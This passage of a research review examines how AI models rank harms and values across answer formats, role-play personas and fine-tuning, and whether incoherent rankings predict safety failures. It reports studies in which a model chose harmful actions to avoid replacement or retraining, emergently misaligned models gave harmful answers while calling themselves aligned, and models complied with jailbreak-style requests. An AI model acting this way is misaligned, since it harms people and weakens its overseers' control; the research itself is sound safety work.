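Chetvergov and colleagues designed STONIC to test whether the response format changes how models rank values in general. They gave 35 configurations of open models the same dilemmas in three formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote a response of their own. The researchers then worked out how each configuration ranked ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, in each format. A rank correlation of 1 between two formats would mean that the rankings were identical.

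| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |

Ratings and choices agreed fairly well, though far from perfectly. In the typical configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counting as half. In one dilemma, GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest, then preferred a different response in all eight comparisons, then wrote an answer about legal options and safety. About half of the 35 configurations, mostly base models, didn't produce enough usable answers for this comparison.

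The lower figures for free text are harder to interpret, because software had to infer the values from what a model wrote. One scoring program found at least one value in 53% of the texts, while the other four found one in more than 96%. Three human annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Some of the disagreement between formats therefore probably comes from differences in how the texts were read.

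Standard personality and values questionnaires agreed less well with models' free-text answers. In *STONIC*, the order of values from a 40-item questionnaire barely correlated with the order from free text (0.04 across 14 configurations). Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, also found that questionnaires gave eight models different profiles from the ones their written answers suggested. The questionnaires also ask about different situations, so format is only part of the explanation.

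Huang had much better results with free text. The models read a dilemma with two courses of action and wrote what they would do, without picking a label or answering yes or no. Two other models, from different companies, then classified each answer. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and whenever both classified an answer as committing to a course, they named the same one. For the typical configuration, the free answers correlated at 0.87 with graded ratings of the same dilemmas. They correlated equally well with the model's forced choices once the biases in those choices had cancelled out.

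The contrast with STONIC probably arises because it is easier to tell which of two actions a text recommends than which of ten values it expresses. Severity judgments resemble Huang's task, so researchers could ask the model which of two harms is worse, let it answer in its own words, and use another model to record the answer.

### Whether people's inconsistency is a defence

People are subject to framing, contrast and omission effects, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a language model. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's biases often serve them well, and proposes deciding whether a model should keep a bias by how well the bias works in practice.

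Omission bias might be defensible, since reluctance to intervene can be sensible when you don't know the whole situation. There is no such defense for preferring option (B), which benefits no one. People also don't show every bias that models do. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, people's yes–no gap was less than half that of the most consistent model.

That comparison may make people look more consistent than they are. The human figure is an average over many participants, and those who tend to say yes can cancel out those who tend to say no. Each model is more like a single participant who has answered many times. It would be fairer to ask the same people both forms of each question and measure the gap between each person's answers.

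Even if people were just as inconsistent, neither set of answers would be a better measurement. Survey researchers vary the order of their questions because people are inconsistent. This works better on models, because a model can answer sixteen versions of a question with no memory of the others. But varying the questions corrects only the researcher's ranking. When a model in use has to weigh two harms, the prompt presents them once, in one order and one wording, and the model's answer may not match the corrected ranking.

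## Role-play: whether a ranking survives a change of character

Most of the severity judgments described so far came from the default persona. A model is incoherent if the judgments it gives in a single character are inconsistent with each other. If its ranking of harms changes when it plays someone else, such as a saint or a demon, it isn't necessarily incoherent, since two people with different values can each have a consistent ranking.

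### Four effects on a ranking

A persona can leave the default ranking intact, reverse it, flatten it or scramble it. Suppose the default persona ranks five harms, from worst to mildest, as a death, a broken leg, a leak of someone's medical records, the theft of a bicycle and a ten-minute delay. These harms make ten pairs. Rank agreement compares a persona's answers with the default persona's:

rank agreement = (pairs judged alike − pairs judged differently) / all pairs

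Kendall's tau compares two sets of answers. It is 1 if every answer is the same and −1 if every answer is the opposite. For consistency within a persona, we can use Kendall's coefficient of consistency, which falls as the number of circular triads rises. A circular triad is a set of three harms in which A is judged worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Five harms can form at most five circular triads. The table applies both measures to five invented personas.

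| Persona | Judgments | Pairs judged as the default does | Rank agreement | Circular triads | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | Same ranking | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist | Theft worst, the rest unchanged | 7 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Demon | Ranking reversed | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bored clerk | Same ranking, but every choice near 50% | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trickster | Each harm worse than the next two, going round in a circle | 7 | 0.4 | 5 | 0 |

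Only the trickster is incoherent in the strict sense. He judges a death worse than a broken leg and a leak, but he judges a stolen bicycle and a delay worse than a death. The cyclist agrees with the default persona on as many pairs as he does, yet her own ranking is coherent. Rank agreement alone therefore can't show whether a persona has unusual values or incoherent ones.

Neither measure detects the clerk's indifference. If neighbouring harms are one unit apart on the default persona's Bradley–Terry scale, the default persona judges a death worse than a delay 98% of the time. The clerk's gaps are a twenty-fifth of that size, so he judges the death worse only 54% of the time. A researcher who reads exact token probabilities will still recover the full ranking, but one who collects a single answer per pair will get nearly random answers and may conclude that the clerk's ranking is partly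 incoherent. Researchers therefore have to report the choice probabilities alongside both measures.

Low agreement between personas also means little unless the default persona ranks acts consistently. Wasson and colleagues used no personas, but when they swapped the order of the vignettes in their fourth block, the agreement between Grok's two rankings of seven acts was −0.71. If that figure had come from comparing the default with a demon persona, it would have looked like a dramatic change of values.

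### Judging harm and wanting it

A villain could agree with the assistant about which harm is worse in all ten pairs of the five harms, yet always prefer to cause the worse one. His preferences would be the opposite of a decent person's, but his severity judgments would be the same, and the two would be consistent. He would even need an accurate ranking to pick the worse harm, such as a broken leg over a delay.

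Two other villains might commit the same crimes. One doesn't care what happens to other people, so all five harms seem equally unimportant to him and his ranking is flat. The other sincerely believes that suffering is good for people, so his ranking is reversed. We couldn't tell which was which from a list of their crimes, so we would have to ask them what they think is worse as well as what they want.

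A model playing a villain could take "worse" to mean worse for the victim, worse in most people's opinion, or worse by the villain's own standards. A sadist might call a death the better outcome by his own standards while knowing that it is the worst one for the victim. Researchers who use personas have to specify which meaning they intend.

### Questionnaires under a hundred personas

The broadest study of personas and moral answers is by Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They had 15 models from six families play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each character answered each of the 30 scored questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times, with a rating from 0 to 5. The questionnaire asks how relevant different considerations are to right and wrong,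 and how much the person agrees with a set of moral statements.

They calculated two numbers from the ratings. Robustness, which describes variation within a character, is 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings that one character gives to one question, averaged over all characters and questions. Susceptibility, which describes variation between characters, is the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings for one question, averaged over all questions.

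Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness, 108, so its repeated ratings typically varied by less than 0.01 points. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest, 3.3, so its ratings typically varied by about 0.3 points. Susceptibility differed much less between models, from 0.66 points for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every model, changing the character moved the ratings more than repeating the question did, about twice as much in DeepSeek V3 and about 80 times as much in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

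Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness. They attribute susceptibility to pretraining because susceptibility varied little and had no clear family pattern. Both inferences seem weak. Models in a family usually share their pretraining methods as well as their post-training, so a difference between families could come from either stage. Family also accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which may be a real pattern that 15 models were too few to confirm.

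High robustness shows that a model repeats its answers, but not that those answers are coherent, because a model could repeat the trickster's answers just as reliably. The researchers made repetition more likely by setting the temperature to 0.1, which raises the ratio between two ratings' probabilities to the tenth power. A model that gives two ratings 60% and 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 would give them 98% and 2% of the time at this setting.

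Two of the characters show a different limitation of susceptibility. The table gives average ratings across all the models for the questionnaire's five moral concerns.

| Character | Fairness | Harm | Authority | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.41 | 4.11 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.95 |
| Persona 86 | 3.51 | 2.91 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.02 |
| Persona 25 | 3.61 | 4.20 | 4.58 | 3.96 | 4.40 |

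With persona 86, the models rate every concern about one point lower than they do without a persona, but they rank the five in the same order. With persona 25, they rank authority and purity first and fairness last, which gives a rank agreement of −0.4. Both personas add to susceptibility, although only persona 25 changes the ranking.

A questionnaire of this kind also can't detect scrambling, because ratings are numbers and numbers always have an order. If a character rates A at 5, B at 4 and C at 3, C can't rank above A. Cycles can appear only when the model compares harms directly. The questions are about how much harm matters to morality in general, and a character could think it matters enormously without having a view on whether a leak is worse than a theft.

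In 13 of the 15 models, ratings on the harm questions varied less between characters than ratings on the whole questionnaire, which is somewhat reassuring. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, found something similar in seven older models, which answered as people with randomly chosen ages, religions, jobs and nationalities. Answers about harm and fairness changed least between personas, and the models' rankings of values with personas correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with their rankings without them. This is the best evidence that personas leave a ranking intact. But ratings near the top of a scale have little room to vary, and ratings averaged over 200 personas can produce the default ranking even if many individual personas produce different ones.

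Forced choices show larger changes. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gave three models 14 personas and asked whom a runaway car should spare. Political personas changed GPT-4o's choices most. As a progressive, it reversed its usual preference for saving people of higher social status, much as the cyclist changed one part of the ranking. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 changed direction more often, but the Llama 2 results deserve little weight. Oh and Demberg re-tested an earlier study that used the same small version of Llama 2 and the same method of generating dilemmas, and found that almost all of the model's apparent priorities reversed when the labels changed.

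When blame is a matter of degree, personas seem to change how much blame models assign. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), four models played 500 characters and judged who was at fault in 131 everyday disputes. In three of the models, every group of characters on average blamed the person telling the story, and authoritarian right-wing characters did so most. These results are also group averages, so they don't show how many individual characters changed sides.

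### Preferences under seven personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured the preferences a model shows under different personas. They gave the open model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and had it choose which one to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included maths problems, stories, coding and harmful requests. As in the utility engineering study, they fitted a utility to each task. They did this for seven personas: the default assistant, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross, whose prompt says that he enjoys suffering and that constructive tasks disgust him.

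Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so the two sets of preferences were only weakly related. An exact reversal would have given −1. One likely reason is that only about a tenth of the tasks came from the collection of harmful requests. Kross could reverse the assistant's preferences on all of those and still have unrelated preferences on the other tasks, such as algebra and short stories.

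Gilg and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. They trained a linear probe by choosing weights so that a weighted sum of the assistant's activations predicted the assistant's utilities. They then applied the probe to the other personas' activations. If the probe captured only the assistant's preferences, its predictions for Kross should have correlated with his utilities at about −0.146, but the correlation was +0.243. The probe apparently measures something that changes with the current persona's preferences, although this correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities.

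They then took 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and read the probe after inserting a reply that complied. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones for the assistant, but 1.15 points higher for Kross. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model that encodes only the content of the text, still scored the harmful tasks lower under Kross. The gap reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the inserted reply. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and at the end of the user's request in both models, it shrank without reversing. It also shrank under Aura, who has no particular preference for harm, so part of the change may come from having any persona prompt.

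Gilg and colleagues have good evidence that the probe doesn't measure obedience to the persona prompt. They added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations on one task and subtracted it on the other, which made each persona choose the boosted task about 95% of the time on average. Kross picked the harmless task when they boosted it, even though his prompt instructed him otherwise.

But none of this shows that Kross ranks severity differently from the assistant. The experiment measured which task the model preferred to do, not which it judged more harmful. A villain who agreed with the assistant about severity would have produced the same reversal.

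### Whether the model stays in character

A model given a persona prompt may not take on the persona. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models play characters less convincingly as the characters become less moral, and that heavily safety-trained models do particularly badly. If a model told to play a villain ranks harms as the assistant would, it may be portraying a villain who shares the assistant's judgments, or it may have failed to take on the role.

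Conversely, a model can leave its default persona without being told to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They used the average difference between the default assistant's activations and those of the roles to define a direction, the Assistant Axis, and measured how close a model was to its default persona along it. They then had other AI systems act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the default when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI.

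A severity scale fitted from fresh, single questions may therefore not describe a model that has spent an hour comforting someone. But the drifted model's ranking could be difficult to measure, because asking "Which of these harms is worse?" might move the model back toward the default assistant. The user's latest message largely predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), and technical questions and clearly defined tasks kept the models near the default.

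A persona's distance from the assistant is also a poor measure of its values. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play a role and then answer a harmful request. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, distance correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in the three models). Researchers have to ask a persona about the harms to learn whether it reverses the ranking or only changes the tone of voice.

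### The user's role

In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (July 2026), Fourie, Ray and Manicom tested whether the user's profession affects a model's moral judgments when the model isn't playing a character. Each conversation began with four messages in which the user mentioned a profession once and discussed ordinary problems at work. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong a single act was, from 0 to 100. The study used 20 professions, ten acts and two models, with 30 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 12,000 conversations.

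The user's profession affected the ratings of every act in both models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rating for killing barely changed, averaging 99.5. GPT-4.1 mini's rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points between professions. When the user had a job such as judge, debt collector or casino pit boss, the model rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing.

Some of this variation may be reasonable. "Breaking the law" could bring to mind a parking offence or a fraud depending on who is asking, and a model that guesses what the user has in mind isn't making a mistake. A ranking that puts killing below law-breaking in general is harder to defend. Fourie and colleagues included no condition without a profession, because in pilot tests the models assumed one anyway, so they could measure how much the rankings differ between professions but not how far each profession moves the model from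 its default.

In their persona experiments, Gilg and colleagues put the description of Damien Kross in the user's message because Gemma has no separate system prompt. A user who asks a model to be a sadist also reveals something about themselves, and the model may be responding to that as well as to its role. Researchers could separate these effects by putting the persona in the system prompt, where the model allows it, and varying the user's profession independently.

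### Training on harmful examples

Developers can also change a model's character through training. After training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, models often behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training brings out a malicious character the model had already learned from its pretraining text. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), the closest anyone has come to evidence of scrambling, proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable.

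A repeat of the questionnaire experiment on four models found that training on insecure code reduced robustness by 75% on average, so the typical spread of repeated ratings roughly quadrupled. Training on secure code, the control, reduced robustness by 60%, so most of the loss came from the additional training itself. Most unstable answers moved by a single point after training on secure code, but moves of two or more points were more common after insecure code. In GPT-4o, 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question received ratings at least four points apart when repeated after training on insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before training.

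Ratings also moved to the ends of the scale. The share of GPT-4o's ratings that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. If severity ratings behaved the same way, a broken leg and a death might both get a 5. The original models gave lower ratings for care and fairness when Costa and Vicente told them to be toxic characters, but the models trained on insecure code, answering without a persona, mostly gave high ratings to everything.

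A harmful model may still recognise harm, like a villain who knows that what he is doing is wrong. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) covers 15 models, including original models, misaligned versions and realigned versions. It reports a correlation of 0.79 between how harmful the models were and how harmful they rated themselves.

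The pattern may depend on the training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained six versions of one Qwen model on different harmful material. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice nearly always said they resembled a misaligned AI system. Those trained on insecure code and on harmful security and legal material always said they resembled an aligned one, although they also often gave harmful answers. All the models overrated the harmfulness of mild answers and underrated that of severe ones. Weckauff and colleagues point out that random error in the ratings would also produce this pattern, which looks like flattening.

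### One mechanism or separate values

The results for Kross suggest that personas share a single evaluative mechanism, in which the model has one internal representation of how favourable an option is and the persona determines which options the model favours. The main evidence is that probes transfer between personas. For all 42 ordered pairs of the seven personas, a probe trained on the first persona predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did. The assistant's probe can also steer every persona's choices, which supports the same interpretation.

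On the other reading, each persona brings its own values and at least partly its own way of representing them. Transfer between personas was far from perfect, and a probe's predictions resembled the preferences of the persona it was trained on more than those of the persona it was applied to. Gilg and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist. Transfer between this model and the ordinary assistant was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05). But the prompted personas ran on Gemma, so this test changed both the model and the way of creating the persona, and either could explain the failure. Transfer did occur with a set of characters trained into a small Llama model, including one that hid malice in helpful-sounding advice.

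The shared mechanism seems more likely for prompted personas in Gemma, and the question is open for larger models and for personas created by training. Neither answer determines whether severity judgments change with the persona. A villain's ranking will reverse along with his preferences if the model answers "which is worse?" according to what its current persona favours, but it will stay intact if the model treats severity as a fact about the world.

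Neither reading predicts cycles by itself, and none of these studies counted cycles in a persona's severity judgments. Role-play would most plausibly produce cycles if the model slipped in and out of character. For example, the model might answer as the assistant on two pairs, judging a death worse than a broken leg and a broken leg worse than a leak, then as the demon on the third, judging the leak worse than the death. The three answers form a cycle, although the assistant and the demon each have a consistent ranking. MINT Lab's explanation for a base model's low monotonicity is similar, since a model without post-training has no default persona to return to.

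## Whether incoherent rankings predict safety failures

If models with incoherent severity judgments also behaved more harmfully, developers could use incoherence as a warning sign. Asking a model which of two harms is worse is quick and safe, whereas finding out what it does under pressure takes elaborate simulations that may still miss the failures that matter. The argument for expecting such a link has three premises:

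1. Severity judgments guide action, so the worse a model judges a harm to be, the less likely it is to commit it or help with it.
2. Role-play disorders these judgments.
3. Disordered judgments restrain a model less than orderly ones do.

If all three premises are true, a model whose severity judgments become less coherent when it plays a character should also have more safety failures, which are harmful actions or harmful help that its developer intended it to refuse. None of the studies discussed here measures both coherence under role-play and safety failures in the same models, so we have to examine the premises one at a time.

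### Weighing a goal against a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager tested the first premise most directly. They built dilemmas in which a model could protect a goal only by committing a harm. They used 18 of the 22 harms on the severity scale they had fitted for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and 14 goals ranging from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. Two of the goals, stopping retraining from changing the model's harmlessness preferences and serving American interests, came from well-known safety tests. Pairing every goal with every harm gave 252 dilemmas.

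They scaled the goals in the same way as the harms, by asking which of two losses would be worse, and the resulting order matched 99% of the model's choices. They then described each dilemma in a few lines, offered the harmful action and refusal as the two options, and calculated the log-odds of the harmful action from the probabilities of the two answer tokens. Neither scale came from a question that compared a goal with a harm, so it was an open question whether the two together would predict these log-odds. The researchers fitted a simple formula:

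log-odds of the harmful action ≈ a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

They tested it on dilemmas left out of the fit. R² is the share of the variation between dilemmas that the prediction accounts for.

| Predictors | R² on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal | 0.234 |
| Severity of the harm | 0.302 |
| Both | 0.558 |
| A separate effect for each goal and each harm | 0.810 |

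The formula worked about equally well (0.557) when they left out every dilemma involving a particular harm and predicted those dilemmas from the harm's severity. This model's severity judgments therefore help predict its choices, but severity alone accounts for only 30% of the variation. The last row of the table shows that some goals and harms influence the choice more or less than their positions on the two scales would suggest. Adding the category of harm to the formula raised R² only to 0.59, which suggests that these differences are not mainly due to safety training that targets certain kinds of harm, such as deception or blackmail.

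Choosing an option is still not the same as acting on it. In a second experiment, the model answered the dilemma and then had to call one of two software tools, one that carried out the harm and one that declined. The researchers also inserted answers themselves, so that they could see what followed an answer the model would rarely give. After an inserted choice of harm, the model called the harmful tool 98% of the time. After an inserted refusal, it did so 3% of the time. Across all the dilemmas, this gives

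P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × P(harmful choice)

A model that chooses the harm half the time will therefore act harmfully about 51% of the time.

The 98% figure is weaker support for the first premise than it looks. The model could see the answer in the conversation and had only two tools, so it mostly had to follow a choice already made. The severity judgment comes before that choice, and the link between the two has an R² of 0.302.

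This experiment also shows that a coherent ranking can do little to restrain a model. One scale fits 98% of Qwen's comparisons between harms, yet Qwen almost always took the harmful action in 135 of the 252 dilemmas and almost never took it in only 62. Some of those actions may be justified, since most people would send a false status message to save a hundred lives. But only six of the 14 goals protect users or the public, and those six account for 108 dilemmas, so at least 27 of the 135 involved other goals, such as avoiding replacement, meeting a deadline or serving American interests.

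### The same dilemma in different settings

Jaipersaud and Creager then rewrote 94 of the dilemmas as short fictional scenarios, which made the model much more likely to refuse. The fitted line was

log-odds in the scenario ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × log-odds in the bare dilemma

If the log-odds of harm were 5 in the bare dilemma, the model would choose the harm 99% of the time. In the scenario, the line predicts log-odds of about −2, or 12%. The dilemmas partly kept their order from most to least likely to end in harm, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The scenarios didn't assign a persona, so they don't test role-play, but they show that context can greatly change how often a model chooses harm while roughly preserving which dilemmas are riskiest.

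The answer format also affected how often the model chose harm. In the same scenarios, it did so 38% of the time when it had to pick a label, 48% when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74% when it had to call one of five tools.

The researchers also put the 94 dilemmas into a simulated mailbox. The model acted harmfully in 45% of runs when the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal, and in 25% when the model had to work this out from open messages. When it also had to find the messages, the rate fell to 3%. This last figure is misleading on its own because 84% of those runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. Of the runs that reached a decision, roughly one in six was harmful.

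Qwen's harmful-action rate on the same dilemmas ranged from 3% to 74%, depending on the setting. Its severity scale can't explain that range, because the scale was fitted only once, from bare comparisons. All these results come from one open model released in 2024, and the link between severity and action may be stronger or weaker in newer models.

### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a well-fitted ranking may not influence behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model in the prompt that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the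 top or bottom third of the model's own ranking.

Judges who didn't know about the incentives picked the essay written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could write better essays, since those written after a direct plea for effort won 76.8% of the time. Letting the models reason before writing didn't make the preferred outcomes any more effective.

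This is a serious problem for reading a fitted utility as a desire, but less of one for the first premise. An assistant that writes equally well whichever worthy cause benefits is behaving as it should. In another part of the experiment, the sponsor would fund something harmful, and the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no sponsor. So the prospect of harm did affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman picked the harmful causes themselves and didn't ask the models how bad each one was, so we can't tell whether the models did worse work for causes they considered worse. They also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

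Other evidence is mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences fitted to models' answers mispredicted the models' choices in the final round of economic games, most consistently for the model's own payoff. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently models worked at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation.

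### Refusals and likely harm

The first premise also covers requests for help, where the relevant behaviour is refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that models from five families represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that coupling the two in training makes refusal more robust. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still comply with it.

Even when refusals follow severity, they may not follow the harm that is likely to result. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, define expected harm as

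expected harm = severity × P(the user carries out the harm, given the model's answer)

A request with severity 5 and a 1% chance of being carried out has an expected harm of 0.05, while one with severity 3 and a 40% chance has an expected harm of 1.2. The researchers had a language model label the prompts in a standard safety test for severity and for how hard the harm would be to carry out, considering the expertise, equipment and time required. They then measured how often models complied.

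In the reported results for one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, compliance generally fell as severity rose, as the first premise predicts. But among requests of similar severity, the model complied more often when the harm was easy to carry out. At level 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 5, it complied with 34% of the easiest requests and none of the hardest. Such a model could have a perfectly coherent severity ranking, use it when deciding what to refuse, and still help most often with the requests most likely to lead to harm. In two large collections of real conversations, most of the harmful requests were for things that are easy to do.

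The formula leaves out how much the model's answer adds to what the person could already do. Someone who wants to do something easy often doesn't need help, so a refusal may prevent little. The easy and hard requests at a given severity level probably also differ in subject, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a study that counts every harmful answer as one failure will miss this problem, and the models with the fewest failures may not cause the least harm.

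### Predicting conduct from values

A more general version of the first premise is that a model's priorities predict its conduct. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* with AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas for AI systems. In one, another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt promising trials for dying patients, and the model must decide whether to conceal it. Each action served certain values, so the researchers could rank 16 values by how often the model chose actions that served them.

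Some of the priorities in these rankings correlate with 28 models' published scores on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models help with misuse such as cybercrime. Models that gave a higher priority to privacy, truthfulness or respect had safer scores (rank correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.40), while those that favored sustainability, learning or care had less safe ones (−0.55, −0.49 and −0.48). All six correlations were statistically significant, whereas testing 16 unrelated values would produce about one significant correlation by chance. The evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests, because the values compete for places in one ranking and many of the models come from the same families.

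The links look much stronger within the dilemmas. For example, actions that served truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve seeking power. But these links are weaker evidence than the HarmBench correlations because they are partly circular. The same language model labelled both the values and the risks of each action, and telling the truth is almost by definition not deception.

These correlations depend on which values a model puts first and don't measure whether its ranking is coherent. They predict a worse safety score for a model that puts care first with perfect consistency than for one that puts privacy first but is often inconsistent.

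Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first when they had to act in the dilemmas. The correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With 16 values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero, so the stated rankings seem unrelated to the revealed ones rather than opposed to them. This counts against the argument from incoherence, because severity judgments are also stated judgments. However, "send confidential internal documents to an unauthorized outside party" is much more specific than "privacy", and the results for Qwen suggest that judgments about specific harms carry over to choices somewhat better.

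A smaller project had mixed results. Tim's Alignment Forum post *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used existing answers to 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. Bradley–Terry rankings fitted to most of the answers predicted the rest with 62% accuracy for o4-mini and 88% for Grok-4, where guessing would give 50%. For most of the four models tested further, the rankings also predicted which of two values would prevail in longer conversations. But this test used only 20 pairs of values, selected because the rankings predicted large differences.

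The rankings mostly failed to predict refusals. Tim reworded borderline requests to appeal to values that the model ranked highly, but this had no overall effect. Grok-4 did comply more often on one of the two sets of questions (p = 0.02), but with four models and two sets, there is about a 15% chance that at least one result would look that strong by luck. Tim suggests that training gives models something like firm rules about refusal, which override their other values. That is plausible, although the rewording was sometimes a poor test. For example, to appeal to Grok-4's high ranking of academic excellence, Tim added a boast about a calculus exam to a request for insulting claims about women drivers, which gave the model little reason to comply.

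If refusals follow firm rules, a model could have badly disordered severity judgments and still refuse reliably. The argument would then apply mainly to situations the rules don't cover, such as unfamiliar dilemmas an agent meets during a task.

### Changing the assigned role

Little evidence supports the second premise. An evil persona can reverse the assistant's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones, but none of the persona studies counted cycles in severity judgments.

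*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring moral judgment and safety together. It tested four models with ten prompting methods, including role prompting, which assigns the model a role such as a safety-conscious assistant. It measured how often each model agreed with human labels on short moral cases and longer Reddit disputes, and how often the model complied with harmful requests designed to get past its refusals. The table compares a plain prompt with the role prompt.

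| Language model | Accuracy, short cases | Accuracy, long disputes | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% → 94% | 50% → 60% | 49% → 30% | 3% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% → 93% | 55% → 61% | 10% → 11% | 29% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% → 92% | 35% → 46% | 74% → 31% | 1% → 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% → 89% | 49% → 57% | 69% → 21% | 1% → 9% |

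Giving the models a safety-conscious role improved accuracy on the long disputes by 6 to 11 percentage points and greatly reduced harmful compliance in every model except Claude, which had little to begin with. Accuracy on the short cases hardly changed. Because such a prompt can affect refusals directly, these results don't show that better moral judgment made the models safer.

The researchers also changed the role in GPT-4.1's prompt from a safety-conscious assistant to a "typical reasonable adult", and its harmful compliance rose from 30% to 40%. Adding that role to another prompt, or adding an ethics professor to the role prompt, changed its accuracy on the original short cases by less than one point. This suggests that a role can affect safety without changing moral judgment much. But the published totals imply only about a hundred harmful requests per prompt, so the ten-point rise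 could be partly chance. The model's accuracy was also above 90%, which left little room for improvement, and accuracy isn't the same as coherence.

ProMoral-Bench does include a test that comes closer to measuring coherence. It measures how much accuracy falls after small edits to 200 of the short cases, half of which change the right answer. A model with stable judgments should lose little accuracy. GPT-4.1 lost 12 points when prompted to work through thought experiments and 11 points when prompted to correct itself. According to the argument from incoherence, both prompts should have made it less safe. Yet its harmful compliance was 16% under the first prompt, the lowest of the ten tested, and 60% under the second, the joint highest.

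In the published figures for all ten prompts, the correlation between lost accuracy and harmful compliance is −0.41 for Claude, −0.19 for GPT-4.1, −0.16 for DeepSeek and 0.01 for Gemini. If incoherent rankings predicted safety failures, these correlations should be positive. With ten prompts per model, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be distinguishable from zero, so these results can't rule out a moderate link, but they don't suggest one either. Lost accuracy is also an imperfect measure of coherence, and the researchers ran the longer prompts on fewer cases.

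### How disorder could weaken restraint

The third premise needs a mechanism linking incoherent rankings to safety failures. A request usually involves one harm, and a model can refuse the request without comparing that harm with any other. A cycle in the model's ranking of three harms therefore has no obvious effect on whether it refuses.

Noise in a model's severity judgments would affect how often it helps with serious harms. Suppose a model refuses whenever a harm seems worse than some threshold, and its impression of each harm varies as in Thurstone's model. If a serious harm is on average one unit above the threshold and the impressions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model would help 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, it would help 31% of the time, even though its average impression is the same.

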